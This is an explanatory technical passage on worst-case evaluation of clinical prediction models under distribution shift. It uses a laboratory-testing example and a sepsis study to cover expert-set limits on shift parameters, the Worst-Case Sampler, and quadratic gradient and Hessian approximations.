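Once the form of the shift is settled, the evaluator can look for the worst case within some initial limits and ask experts whether it could happen. Thams and colleagues suggest showing the experts the policy as a pair of testing rates, together with the loss, and tightening the limits if the policy is unrealistic. They illustrate this with three imagined rounds of the laboratory example, using s = δ₀ + δ₁Y. The reader can check their results with the error formula from the original example, ½ · [0.69 q₀ + (1 − q₁) + 0.07 q₁], where q₀ and q₁ are the proportions of healthy and sick patients who are tested.

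| Limits | Worst policy | Error rate from the formula | Accuracy reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Test all healthy and no sick patients | ½ · (0.69 + 1) = 85% | 16% |
| δ₁ from −1 to 1 | Test nobody | ½ · 1 = 50% | 50% |
| δ₀ from −1.05 to 1.05, δ₁ = 0 | Test 11% of healthy and 49% of sick patients | ½ · (0.08 + 0.51 + 0.03) = 31% | 69% |

Without limits, the formula gives an accuracy of about 15%, slightly below the reported 16%. The other two results match. No hospital would test only its healthy patients, so the experts reject that policy. A limit on the overall testing rate would not have excluded it, because half of all patients would still undergo the test.

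The experts therefore limit δ₁, which controls how differently the sick and the healthy are treated. Any δ₁ of −1 or more keeps the log-odds of a test at least 1 higher for sick patients than for healthy ones. Testing one more sick patient removes 0.93 expected errors, and testing one more healthy patient adds 0.69. As long as doctors test the sick more often than the healthy, testing removes more expected errors than it adds, and the worst policy is to test nobody. Any limit on δ₁ up to about 2.3 in either direction would give the same 50%, so the exact limit hardly matters.

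A hospital that never orders the test is also implausible, so in the last round the experts allow only a uniform change that lowers the overall rate of testing by at most 20 percentage points. This reduction is the worst case, because a uniform increase of the same size in log-odds would raise the error rate only from 25% to 26%.

The main advantage of a shift function over a single measure of size, such as the proportion of patients in a worst-case subpopulation, is control over the form of the change. This control also gives the experts more ways to influence the result.

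### Shrinking the set until the model passes

In each round, the experts see a bad result and remove the policy that caused it. If they continue for long enough, any model that is acceptable at its original hospital will pass. This can happen even if the experts are honest, because most bad cases look far-fetched to someone who is hoping for a reason to exclude them.

A single revision to the experts' constraints can decide whether the model passes. Between the last two rounds, the experts limited the change in the overall testing rate to 20 percentage points and required the same change in log-odds for sick and healthy patients. Suppose they had added only the limit and still allowed δ₁ to fall to −1. The worst policy would then test 20% of healthy patients and 40% of sick patients, and the model would err on 38% of all patients instead of 31%. If the hospital accepts an error rate of up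 to 35%, the model passes only because the experts assumed that the log-odds of testing would fall equally for both groups.

The simplest safeguard is for the experts to set the limits before anyone computes a loss, by writing down which testing rates they would find believable and why. The evaluator then runs the model's losses through the calculation. Later rounds may still be necessary, because nobody can foresee every combination that a set of limits allows. In those rounds, the experts can judge the worst policy from its testing rates alone and see the loss after they have decided. The evaluator should also publish the limits and result of every round, so that readers can see which revision changed the result.

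It helps to involve some experts who have no stake in the outcome, though they can be hard to find. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that two of the three specialists who gave estimates for a planned clinical trial had helped write its grant application.

### Asking experts for numbers

Statisticians who work with missing data have a similar problem. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for multivariable missing data using multiple imputation*, describe a method that fills in missing values and then shifts them by an amount δ, in case people who didn't answer differ from those who did. For a binary variable, δ is a shift in log-odds. Analysts cannot estimate δ from the data, so they have to supply it and usually try a range of values.

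Few clinicians can name a plausible δ directly. According to *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017), questions put to experts should let them use their knowledge without "mental gymnastics", and software should immediately show them what their answers imply. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) notes that log-odds are often better for modelling, but that clinicians may find differences in probability easier to give. It also says that experts can't estimate interaction parameters directly, because nobody observes them in practice. The parameter δ₁ is such an interaction because it measures how much more one group's log-odds change than another's.

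The evaluator can instead ask experts for the lowest and highest plausible testing rates in each group and convert the answers. Suppose they give 15% to 40% for healthy patients and 50% to 85% for sick patients. Subtracting each group's present log-odds of testing from the log-odds of these rates gives limits of −0.73 to 0.59 for δ_H and −1 to 0.73 for δ_S. The worst policy within these limits tests 40% of the healthy and 50% of the sick, and its error rate is about 40%. An expert who had pictured a hospital that tests few patients in either group, with rates of 15% and 50%, would have expected an error rate of 32%. The evaluator should therefore show the experts the worst combination as well as the separate limits.

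Experts also tend to be overconfident, which here makes the limits too narrow and the worst-case loss too low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the four-step IDEA protocol to counter this. Each expert first studies the problem alone and gives estimates with written reasons. The group then discusses the points of greatest disagreement, each expert submits revised estimates, and the organisers combine them. The study uses the median at the discussion stage to reduce the influence of outliers. For a worst-case evaluation, it would be wise to test the outlying limits too, because the expert who gave them may be the only one who has worked at a hospital with an unusual policy.

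The comparison of elicitation methods mentioned above also used ten seed questions. The organisers of an elicitation know or will learn the answers to such questions. The classical method gives more weight to experts who answer them well. An evaluator with records from several hospitals could ask the experts to guess the testing rates at some of those hospitals before asking about the new one.

### Setting limits from past differences

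Records from other hospitals, or from earlier years at the same hospital, can provide limits that nobody chose to suit the model. Suppose the evaluator has testing rates from three more hospitals. The figures here are invented, and the last two columns give each hospital's difference from the original hospital in log-odds.

| Hospital | Healthy tested | Sick tested | δ₀ | δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
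| Original | 27% | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 20% | 70% | −0.39 | 0.23 |
| C | 35% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| D | 15% | 55% | −0.73 | −0.06 |

If the limits are the smallest and largest values in each column, the worst policy is hospital D's, under which the model would be wrong about 30% of patients. The small values of δ₁ somewhat support the assumption that hospitals differ mainly in how much they test and less in whom they select.

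Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainty Sets for Distributionally Robust Bandits Using Structural Equation Models*, set limits this way for a related problem, evaluating rules that choose actions. They first test whether each variable's distribution, given its causes, differs between datasets, and model only the variables for which it does. For each of these, they fit an equation on several subsets of past data, then let each coefficient range between its smallest and largest fitted values. For binary variables, the equations describe log-odds. The resulting uncertainty sets gave more accurate evaluations than sets defined by a general distance from the training distribution, particularly for large shifts.

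The range of a few past cases is probably too narrow. If the new hospital is no more unusual than the n hospitals on record, the chance that its testing rate for healthy patients falls outside their range is 2/(n + 1). This chance is 40% with the four hospitals in the table and would be 5% with 39. A cautious evaluator can widen the limits. Doubling them in the example raises the worst-case error rate from 30% to 36%.

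Chance has the opposite effect and makes hospitals look more different than they are. For a group of m patients with testing rate p, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(m · p · (1 − p)). With 100 sick patients at each hospital and a true rate of 73% at both, the estimated log-odds would typically differ by about 0.3. Differences of that size between small hospitals may not reflect any difference in policy. The evaluator should also match the interval between past records to the model's expected time in use, because year-to-year changes understate what can happen over five years.

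Past records also can't supply limits for changes that have never happened. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, build a set of plausible futures to train more durable clinical models. They fit a separate model to each past period and to the present, form weighted mixtures of these models, and keep the mixtures that still predict well on held-out current data. This filter keeps the trained model from guarding against practices hospitals have abandoned. In an evaluation, it could also remove the abrupt changes the evaluator most needs to see, because a future very unlike the present will tend to fail it. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) allows for future shifts that are scaled-up versions of past ones and adds a separate allowance for directions in which no shift has yet occurred.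 For test ordering, the evaluator might take the limits on δ₀ from past differences and ask experts for a limit on an age-dependent change that no hospital on record has made.

A new hospital that can't share outcomes may be able to share basic facts about its patients. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) examines studies that researchers repeated at many sites. On a comparable scale, the sites tended to differ at least as much in participants' measured characteristics as in how outcomes depended on those characteristics. If the same pattern held for hospitals, measured differences between patients would help to estimate an upper limit on the unmeasured differences in how outcomes depend on those measurements, but replicated experiments are weak evidence about clinical records.

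Research on robust training offers other ways to choose the size of a set, but not all of them suit an evaluation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) observes that researchers often choose the size by rule of thumb or even arbitrarily. It proposes holding out the most extreme fifths of the training data in turn and choosing the size that gives the best accuracy for minority groups. This works because training with a different size produces a different model. An evaluator's model is fixed, so its accuracy on held-out data doesn't depend on the limits on δ and can't be used to choose them.

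Methods that compare the set with shifts that have occurred are more useful. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the size near a high quantile of past forecast errors and adds a term to the training objective to keep the set from collapsing. An evaluator could similarly use a high quantile of past changes in log-odds. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adjusts the size using only past data, aiming for 90% coverage, though the actual coverage may differ. It also distinguishes coverage of the loss from coverage of the distribution. The laboratory example shows the difference, because a hospital that tests 60% of healthy and 90% of sick patients lies outside the limits of the last expert round, yet the model's error rate there is 29%, below the worst-case figure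 of 31%. An evaluator who tries the limits on past moves should therefore check the testing rates as well as the losses.

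## Computing the loss on the worst-off subpopulation

A shift function needs a form and limits, and experts may not be able to supply either. Subbaswamy and colleagues ask for a single number instead, the proportion 1−α of the data to keep. The evaluator then looks for the subset of that size on which the model performs worst. The evaluator may select patients only by the mutable variables W and the immutable variables Z, and must keep the original distribution of Z.

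### Selecting on expected loss

Suppose the laboratory example has 100 healthy and 100 sick patients and the proportion is 0.8. Only test ordering may change, so the frequency of disease must stay the same, and the evaluator keeps 80 patients from each group.

Doctors tested 27 of the healthy patients, and the model errs on 69% of those and on none of the rest. The worst 80 healthy patients are therefore the 27 tested ones and any 53 of the others. Among the sick, the model errs on all 27 untested patients and on 7% of the 73 tested ones, so the worst 80 are the 27 untested patients and 53 of the tested. The expected number of errors is

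27 × 0.69 + 27 × 1 + 53 × 0.07 ≈ 49

out of 160, an error rate of 31%. Accuracy falls from 75% to 69%. The 160 patients resemble those of a hospital that tests 34% of its healthy patients and 66% of its sick ones.

It would be a mistake to keep the patients whom the model actually got wrong. The model errs on a quarter of all patients, so that rule would give an error rate of 100% at any proportion up to 0.25, whatever the reason for the errors. The selection uses the expected loss instead,

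m(W, Z) = E[ℓ | W, Z],

which is the same for all patients with the same values of W and Z. Let r(W, Z), between 0 and 1, be the share of such patients whom the evaluator keeps. The worst-case loss is the maximum over r of

E[r(W, Z) · m(W, Z)] / (1−α),

subject to E[r(W, Z) | Z] = 1−α for every value of Z. The constraint preserves the distribution of Z, and dividing by 1−α turns the total into an average over the patients kept.

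Averaging the loss over a subpopulation is importance weighting with a cap. Keeping a share r of a group of patients gives each patient in that group a weight of r/(1−α), where 1−α is the proportion of all patients kept. Since r cannot exceed 1, the largest possible weight is 1/(1−α), which is 1.25 at a proportion of 0.8 and 2 at 0.5. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that the robustness set contains every Q(W | Z) that is nowhere more than 1/(1−α) times P(W | Z).

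### The dual as an average above a cut-off

With many variables, nobody could try every possible r. Fortunately, the constraint applies separately to each value of Z, so the solution has a simple form. Among patients with the same Z, the evaluator sorts by expected loss and keeps the top 1−α. Let c(Z) be the cut-off, which is the α-quantile of the expected loss in that group. The worst-case loss is then

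E[c(Z) + (m(W, Z) − c(Z))₊ / (1−α)],

where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

Each patient above the cut-off has an expected loss of c(Z) plus some excess. The formula averages the excess over the patients kept and adds back the cut-off, which gives their average loss. The original problem maximises this loss over ways of selecting patients. Its dual, which has the same answer, minimises the formula over cut-offs, so any other cut-off gives a value at least as high as the true worst case.

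Suppose the proportion is 0.5. Most healthy patients are untested and have an expected loss of 0, so their cut-off is 0, and the average loss in the worst-off half of them is 0.27 × 0.69/0.5 = 0.37. Most sick patients are tested and have an expected loss of 0.07, so their cut-off is 0.07, and the average loss in their worst-off half is 0.07 + 0.27 × 0.93/0.5 = 0.57. Half of the patients are sick, so the error rate is the mean of the two averages, 47%, and the accuracy is 53%.

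### The Worst-Case Sampler

In real records the expected loss and the cut-off are both unknown. Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate them with an algorithm called the Worst-Case Sampler:

1. Divide the data into K parts, called folds, and set one aside.
2. On the remaining data, fit a model m̂ that predicts the loss from W and Z.
3. On the same data, fit a model ĉ that predicts the α-quantile of m̂ from Z. This is ordinary quantile regression.
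4. For each patient i in the fold set aside, compute m̂ᵢ and ĉᵢ. Let rᵢ be 1 if m̂ᵢ exceeds ĉᵢ and 0 otherwise.
5. Repeat for every fold, then average the following quantity over all patients:

ĉᵢ + (m̂ᵢ − ĉᵢ)₊ / (1−α) + rᵢ(ℓᵢ − m̂ᵢ) / (1−α).

The first two terms are the dual with estimates in place of the true values. The third is a correction that compares the selected patients' actual losses with their predicted losses. The folds keep a patient's own loss from influencing whether the algorithm selects that patient. Without them, the algorithm could select patients on whom the model had erred by chance and overstate the worst case.

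The correction is needed because flexible machine-learning methods usually pull extreme predictions towards the average. Suppose that m̂ predicts a loss of 0.55 for tested healthy patients, whose true expected loss is 0.69, and 0.85 for untested sick patients, whose true expected loss is 1. At a proportion of 0.5, the first two terms alone give an error rate of 39% instead of 47%. The actual losses in these two groups exceed the predictions by 0.14 and 0.15 on average, so the correction adds the missing 8 percentage points.

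For a selected patient, m̂ᵢ cancels out of the formula and leaves ĉᵢ + (ℓᵢ − ĉᵢ)/(1−α). The predicted loss therefore affects only which patients are selected, and the estimate of the subpopulation's loss uses their actual losses. If the algorithm selects exactly 1−α of the patients at each value of Z, the cut-offs also cancel, and the estimate is the average actual loss of the selected patients. Small errors in m̂ mostly swap patients close to the cut-off for others with nearly the same expected loss, so they change the average very little.

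In practice, this lets the evaluator choose any method for fitting m̂ and ĉ, provided the fits are accurate enough. Subbaswamy and colleagues give conditions under which the error of the final estimate shrinks like N^(−1/2) in a sample of N patients, even if the errors of the two fitted models shrink only slightly faster than N^(−1/3). Halving an error takes four times as much data at the first rate and eight times as much at the second. The final estimate is also approximately normal, so the evaluator can attach a confidence interval. If the fitted models never approach the truth, the estimate won't either. If they approach it too slowly, the estimate may still approach the true value while the confidence interval is wrong.

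### Small subpopulations and discrete variables

Estimates become less reliable as the proportion falls. At a proportion of 0.05, each selected patient's loss counts 20 times, and the variance formula contains the factor 1/(1−α)². *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* (2021) reports the same problem for predefined groups of patients, where small samples and few events made the performance estimates imprecise.

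An evaluator can see from a wide confidence interval that an estimate is imprecise, but the estimate may also be biased without any such sign. If a small group has a high loss, the model m̂ may smooth it out, and the algorithm will then fail to select the group. The correction cannot fix this because it uses only the losses of selected patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore caution that the method may underestimate the worst case at small proportions unless the dataset is large.

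Discrete variables cause a different problem, because many patients can have the same expected loss. In the laboratory example, at a proportion of 0.5, the cut-off for healthy patients is 0, and 73% of them have an expected loss of exactly 0. Selecting only patients above the cut-off keeps 27% of the group, and including those at the cut-off keeps everyone, so neither rule keeps half. The theory behind the confidence interval assumes there are no such ties, but they are bound to occur when the only mutable variable is whether doctors ordered a test.

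The evaluator can break the ties by choosing a small value ε and adding a random number between 0 and ε to each predicted loss. This raises the worst-case loss by at most ε. Subbaswamy and colleagues used an ε of 0.00001, a thousandth of a percentage point.

### Shifts in covariates alone

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, treat the case with no immutable variables. The evaluator picks some attributes, such as age and race, and finds the worst subpopulation that those attributes can define. Without immutable variables, the cut-off is one number instead of a function. The average above it is called conditional value-at-risk in finance, where it is a standard measure of risk. The paper uses α for the proportion itself, not for the part left out.

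This version suits questions about who the patients are. Li and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors vary significantly between groups defined by age and race together, in ways that neither attribute shows by itself. A search over subpopulations covers such combinations without anyone having to list them. The evaluator can set the proportion to the share of the smallest group they want to protect. If they want to protect patients of every race aged 50 or over, that share is 5% of the warfarin data. The attributes can also be images or text, because their complexity affects the error bound only through how well the fitted model predicts losses on new data.

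The covariate-only version is wrong about changes in testing policy. In the laboratory example, the model errs on 27% of untested patients and 24% of tested ones. If the test order is the only attribute, the worst subpopulation consists of untested patients, and the worst-case error rate is 27% at any proportion of a half or less. The error rate at the hospital that tests everyone is 38%. The worst-case estimate is too low because the search keeps the original mix of tested patients, 73% of whom are sick, while only half are sick under universal testing. Making disease immutable and selecting within each disease group corrects this.

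In the 2021 conference version of their paper, Li and colleagues plug estimates into the dual without a correction. In the 2024 version, they add a correction like the one in the Worst-Case Sampler, except that they recompute the cut-off in the main term on the held-out data. They also argue that the Worst-Case Sampler is not properly corrected, because it treats the cut-off as a separate unknown, and that its proof contains errors.

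The proof may need repair, but the estimator looks sounder than this criticism implies. For patients with a given Z, the derivative of the dual with respect to the cut-off is

1 − P(m > c | Z) / (1−α).

At the true cut-off, exactly 1−α of the group lies above it, so the dual's derivative is zero and a slightly wrong cut-off has almost no effect. Ties can make the effect larger, since noise as small as 0.00001 helps only if the cut-off is almost exactly right. For healthy patients at a proportion of 0.5, an estimated cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0 would raise the estimated error rate from 37% to 40%. A wrong cut-off on its own can only raise the dual, so the mistake is on the cautious side.

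### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried their method on models that diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency-department encounters over four years at one hospital, Hospital A. Of the patients, 2.1% had sepsis. The models used 17 features drawn from vital signs, laboratory tests and demographics. The researchers set aside 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained on the rest.

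They treated the test order as mutable and sepsis, age and gender as immutable. They used 0–1 loss and ten folds to estimate the accuracy of an ordinary random forest (the "classical" model) on the worst-off subpopulation at a range of proportions. Accuracy fell as the subpopulation's proportion fell.

To check the estimates in practice, the model was applied to 96,574 encounters at Hospital B, in the same network as Hospital A. The two hospitals had very similar age distributions, and 42% of patients at A and 39% at B were female. But doctors ordered the blood lactate test for 11% of patients at A and 23% at B. The worst-case subpopulation from Hospital A reached the same 23% testing rate at a subpopulation proportion of 0.39. The model was less accurate at Hospital B than at A, and its accuracy at B was roughly equal to the estimate for that proportion, well within the estimate's 95% confidence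 interval.

The result is encouraging, but a worst case should be a lower bound on accuracy, and nothing in the method ensures that it will match the accuracy observed at Hospital B. The proportion of 0.39 also came from Hospital B's testing rate, which an evaluator would not normally know in advance. Nor does matching the overall rate guarantee that Hospital B's policy belongs to the robustness set. At 0.39, the probability of a test can rise to at most 2.6 times its original value in any group of patients. The overall rate at B was 2.1 times the rate at A, but the rate for some groups may have risen beyond the 2.6 limit.

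The third complication is that sepsis was more common at Hospital B, at 2.8%, but the evaluation held the frequency of sepsis fixed. A model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 97.9% of patients at A and 97.2% at B, so some of the observed fall may be unrelated to test ordering. Most importantly, the comparison covers only one pair of hospitals, so it shows that the estimate can come close to a real change but not how often it will.

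The researchers also compared the classical model with a robust one, trained to be stable when test ordering changes. They weighted each training patient by the inverse of the probability of that patient's test order, given sepsis status and demographics. In the weighted data, testing is almost unrelated to these variables, so the model is less likely to learn to treat an order as a sign of disease. They evaluated each model on its own worst-case subpopulation. The robust model's advantage grew as the subpopulation's proportion fell, and was statistically significant at 0.1 and below. At 0.1, the subpopulation has 1,000 patients, of whom only about 21 have sepsis.

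A second comparison was between the classical model and qSOFA, a simple warning score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Both were tested on the subpopulations that were worst for the classical model, which put that model at a disadvantage. It was still significantly more accurate than qSOFA at every proportion.

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance over patient subpopulations* points out that the best achievable performance differs between groups, so a high loss may only mean that the cases are hard. Comparing two methods on the same patients helps with this problem. But accuracy is a poor measure for a rare disease because it counts a missed case of sepsis the same as a false alarm, so the classical model's higher accuracy does not show that it finds more sepsis than qSOFA.

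The correlation between sepsis and test orders fell as the worst-case subpopulations became smaller. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model will do worse at hospitals that test widely than at hospitals that test selectively, as in the laboratory example. But even doubling the testing rate reduced accuracy only slightly, and they judge the model safe under a wide range of testing policies. Because they measured overall accuracy, that judgement does not cover the number of missed cases.

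### Implausible policies within a plausible proportion

A proportion gives little information about which policies the robustness set contains, even if it seems easy to choose. In the laboratory example, the worst cases are as follows.

| Proportion kept | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 46% | 53% |
| 0.27 | 100% | 0% | 15% |

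Below a proportion of 0.54, the worst policy tests healthy patients more often than sick ones. At 0.27 it tests all of the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, so the loss can't get any worse at smaller proportions. Thams and colleagues object that an evaluator might think a 20% subpopulation reasonable without realising that it allows a hospital to test patients this way.

A larger proportion excludes the reversal, but it also excludes policies that experts would accept. In the last of the three expert rounds described earlier, the worst policy cut testing to 11% of healthy patients and 49% of sick patients. That leaves 51% of the sick untested, but only 27 of every 100 sick patients in the original data are untested. To match this policy, a subpopulation can include at most 27/0.51 = 53 of every 100 sick patients, so the proportion cannot exceed 0.53. At 0.53, the worst policy tests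 51% of healthy patients and 49% of sick patients, and accuracy is 55%, compared with 69% under the policy from the expert round.

The hospital that tests everyone is an even harder case. Only 27 of every 100 healthy patients in the data had the test, so the proportion must be 0.27 or less. The set then contains every possible policy. The model is correct for 62% of patients under universal testing, but the evaluation would give a figure of 15%.

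Both examples arise because the cap on the weights limits how much more common any kind of case can become, but not which kinds become more common together. In the reweighted data, healthy people can therefore be tested more often while sick people are tested less often.

Records from other hospitals make the choice of proportion less arbitrary. Of the invented hospitals used earlier to set limits on δ, hospital D is the most extreme by this measure. It leaves 45% of sick patients untested, compared with 27% at the original hospital, so a proportion of 27/45 = 0.6 is just small enough to include its policy. That proportion also includes the policies of hospitals B and C. The worst policy at 0.6 tests 45% of healthy and 55% of sick patients and gives an error rate of 40%, compared with 30% under hospital D's policy. It tests sick patients as rarely as hospital D does but healthy patients more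 often than any hospital on record, and experts may well find that combination implausible.

Thams and colleagues nevertheless describe the two approaches as complementary. The subpopulation method needs no parametric form, so it can find a harmful pattern that nobody thought to include in a shift function, such as less testing of sick patients in a narrow age range. A good result is also more general, because a loss that is acceptable at a proportion of 0.6 is acceptable under every policy that makes no kind of case more than 1.67 times as common.

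A bad result is harder to interpret, because an implausible policy may have caused it, and the accuracy alone does not show which policy was used. The worst cases at a proportion of 0.8 and in the last expert round both have 69% accuracy, but the hospital tests half of its patients in one and 30% in the other.

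## Computing the worst loss over changes with named parameters

With a shift function, every value of δ corresponds to a testing policy. To find the worst policy, the evaluator must estimate the model's loss at any given δ and search the permitted values for the highest loss. Importance weighting gives good estimates in the laboratory example, but it fails for some other kinds of change, and the search is hard. For small changes, Thams and colleagues replace the weighted estimate with a quadratic approximation that is much easier to maximise.

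### Weights for a given δ

If only the testing policy changes, the weight of a patient whose log-odds of a test are η is

w = e^(s·O) · (1 + e^η) / (1 + e^(η+s)),

where s is the value of the shift function for that patient. This is the new probability of the patient's test status divided by the old one. In the last of the three expert rounds, the worst policy was a uniform change of δ = −1.05, which gives the following weights.

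| Group | Old probability | New probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, healthy | 0.731 | 0.886 | 1.21 |
| Untested, sick | 0.269 | 0.512 | 1.91 |
| Tested, healthy | 0.269 | 0.114 | 0.42 |
| Tested, sick | 0.731 | 0.488 | 0.67 |

Before the shift, 13.4% of all cases are errors on untested sick patients, 9.3% are errors on tested healthy patients and 2.4% are errors on tested sick patients. Multiplying each percentage by its weight and adding the results gives an error rate of 31.2% after the shift, or an accuracy of 68.8%.

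In this example, no patient's weight can exceed 1/0.269, or about 3.7, whatever the value of δ, because a new probability cannot exceed 1. In a simulation that also included age, Thams and colleagues found that the weighted estimate stayed very close to the true loss even for large changes in the log-odds of testing.

### Why the variance explodes

In the same simulation, the researchers also shifted the average age of the patients, and the variance of the weighted estimate rose dramatically. Age followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit on its weights. If X has mean 0 and variance 1 and the shift raises its mean by δ, the weight is

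w = exp(δX − δ²/2).

The average weight is 1 for every δ, but the average squared weight is exp(δ²). A common rule of thumb is to divide the sample size by exp(δ²) to estimate how many unweighted cases would be equally informative.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Average squared weight | Equivalent size of a sample of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 55 | 180 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1 |

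After a shift of three standard deviations, half of the new population lies more than three standard deviations above the old mean. Only about 13 of the 10,000 original patients do, and they have to represent that half. More generally, *Causality and Distribution Shift* (Thams, 2022) explains that if the original density is close to zero somewhere the new density is not, the weights can be very large, and so can the variance of the estimate.

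### Why the search is hard

A search that always moves toward higher loss can miss the worst case, because the loss can rise in more than one direction. In the laboratory example, a small uniform increase in testing reduces the error rate from 25.2% to 24.8% at δ = 0.32. The error rate rises again with larger increases, and it also rises if testing falls. Suppose δ can range from −2 to 2. If the search starts at δ = 1, it will stop at δ = 2, where the error rate is 31%, and miss the 39% at δ = −2.

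The evaluator can plot the loss over the whole range when there is one parameter, but with 31 parameters, trying every combination of just two values for each would take more than two billion evaluations. Maximising a function with several peaks is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every such problem in a time that grows manageably with the number of parameters.

### The quadratic approximation

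Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near δ = 0 by

E_δ[ℓ] ≈ E[ℓ] + δᵀG + ½ δᵀHδ.

E_δ is the average under the shifted distribution, and E is the average under the original one. G, the shift gradient, is the slope of the loss at δ = 0, and H, the shift Hessian, is the curvature of the loss there. With a single parameter, G and H are ordinary numbers, and the formula is the usual second-order Taylor expansion.

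Both G and H are averages over the original data. To see why, take the uniform shift s = δ and let p be a patient's present probability of a test. The logarithm of the weight is

δO + log(1 + e^η) − log(1 + e^(η+δ)).

Its first derivative at δ = 0 is O − p, the difference between what happened to the patient and what the present policy would lead one to expect. This difference is called a residual. Since the weight itself equals 1 at δ = 0, its own first derivative there is also O − p, and its second derivative is (O − p)² − p(1 − p). Multiplying these by the loss and averaging gives

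G = E[ℓ · (O − p)] and H = E[ℓ · ((O − p)² − p(1 − p))].

Among patients with the same age and disease status, the residual averages zero and its square averages p(1 − p). The gradient G is therefore the average covariance, within these groups, of the loss with the test order, and the Hessian H is the average covariance of the loss with the squared residual. G is positive if the model does worse on tested patients than on otherwise similar untested ones. H is positive if the model does worse on patients whose test status was unlikely given their age and disease status.

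The laboratory example shows the calculation. The variance p(1 − p) is 0.197 for both healthy and sick patients.

| Group | Share × error rate | Residual | Part of G | Squared residual minus variance | Part of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested, healthy | 0 | −0.269 | 0 | −0.124 | 0 |
| Untested, sick | 0.134 | −0.731 | −0.098 | 0.338 | 0.045 |
| Tested, healthy | 0.093 | 0.731 | 0.068 | 0.338 | 0.031 |
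| Tested, sick | 0.024 | 0.269 | 0.007 | −0.124 | −0.003 |

The columns add up to G = −0.024 and H = 0.074, allowing for rounding. The approximate error rate is therefore 0.252 − 0.024δ + 0.037δ².

| δ | Predicted accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| −1.05 | 68.2% | 68.8% |
| −2 | 55% | 61% |
| −4 | 6% | 52% |

The approximation is good for the change that the experts accepted but useless for a change of −4, because the true error rate levels off at 50% as testing stops, while the quadratic keeps rising and eventually exceeds 100%. When the change is limited to between −2 and 2, the approximation still gives the correct worst value, −2, but overstates the error rate there. Thams and colleagues found the same worst value over this range with cross-entropy, a loss that scores predicted probabilities.

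### Several parameters and several mechanisms

If δ has several components, we multiply each residual by the derivative of the shift function with respect to each component. For the separate changes in healthy and sick patients, δ_H and δ_S, the gradient is (0.068, −0.092). The Hessian's diagonal entries are 0.031 and 0.042. Its other entries are zero because no patient belongs to both groups.

When two mechanisms change at once, the Hessian also contains the covariance of the loss with the product of their residuals. If the age of the patients and the testing policy can both change, for example, this entry is positive when the model does especially badly on older patients who unexpectedly had the test and on younger patients who unexpectedly did not. Raising both age and testing would then increase the loss by more than the sum of the two separate effects.

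The formulas also work for continuous variables. If the average age rises by δ standard deviations, the gradient is the covariance of the loss with age, divided by the standard deviation of age. The Hessian is the covariance of the loss with the squared distance from the average age, divided by the variance of age. A model that does badly on both the youngest and the oldest patients may have a gradient of zero and a large Hessian, so a shift in either direction would raise its average loss.

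### Estimating the gradient and the Hessian

In real records, neither the probability of a test nor the average loss at each value of Z is known. Thams and colleagues estimate them from the evaluation data in five steps:

1. For each variable that can change, fit a model that predicts it from the variables Z on which its mechanism depends. For a binary variable, this is a model of its probability. (For other exponential families, predict the features T(W).)
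2. Fit another model that predicts the loss from the same Z.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual values to give every case a residual for the variable and a residual for the loss.
4. Estimate the gradient by multiplying the two residuals and the derivative of the shift function, then averaging over all cases.
5. Estimate each mechanism's part of the Hessian by averaging the loss residual times the square of the variable's residual, again with the derivatives of the shift function. For two different mechanisms, average the product of their residuals and the loss minus its overall mean.

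If the shift function is nonlinear in δ, step 5 needs an extra term for the function's second derivative. In this example, the shift functions for test ordering are all linear in δ, so that term is zero.

As in the Worst-Case Sampler, the models can be fitted on different cases from those used in the averages. The gradient's error depends on the product of the two fitted models' errors, so the gradient is correct in a large sample if either model is correct. However, a mistake in either model can distort the Hessian.

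The quadratic method sometimes needs less information than weighting does. To evaluate a variance-scaled mean shift of a normal variable, the evaluator has to estimate only the variable's mean at each value of Z. To compute the weights, the evaluator would also have to estimate its variance, which is much harder if the variable has many dimensions.

The approximation also has a far lower variance for large shifts. Thams and colleagues compare the two methods on a normal variable X whose mean moves from 0 to δ, using X itself in place of a loss. In this case the approximation is exactly right on average. At δ = 1, the variance of the weighted estimate is 1.7 times that of the quadratic one; at δ = 3, it is about 1,250 times as high. (These ratios correct a slip in the paper's formula for the Hessian, which omits a subtraction of 1. The variance of the quadratic estimate still grows like δ⁴,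 compared with roughly δ² · exp(δ²) for the weighted one.)

### The trust-region problem

The evaluator now has to find the δ that maximises the quadratic. If the size of the change may not exceed λ, the problem is to maximise

δᵀG + ½ δᵀHδ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ λ,

where ‖δ‖ is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared components. Optimisation researchers call this the trust-region problem. The quadratic can curve upwards in some directions, so it is generally not concave, and an uphill search could still stop at the wrong point. But with only this one constraint, the problem has a special structure that lets an algorithm find the best solution in polynomial time.

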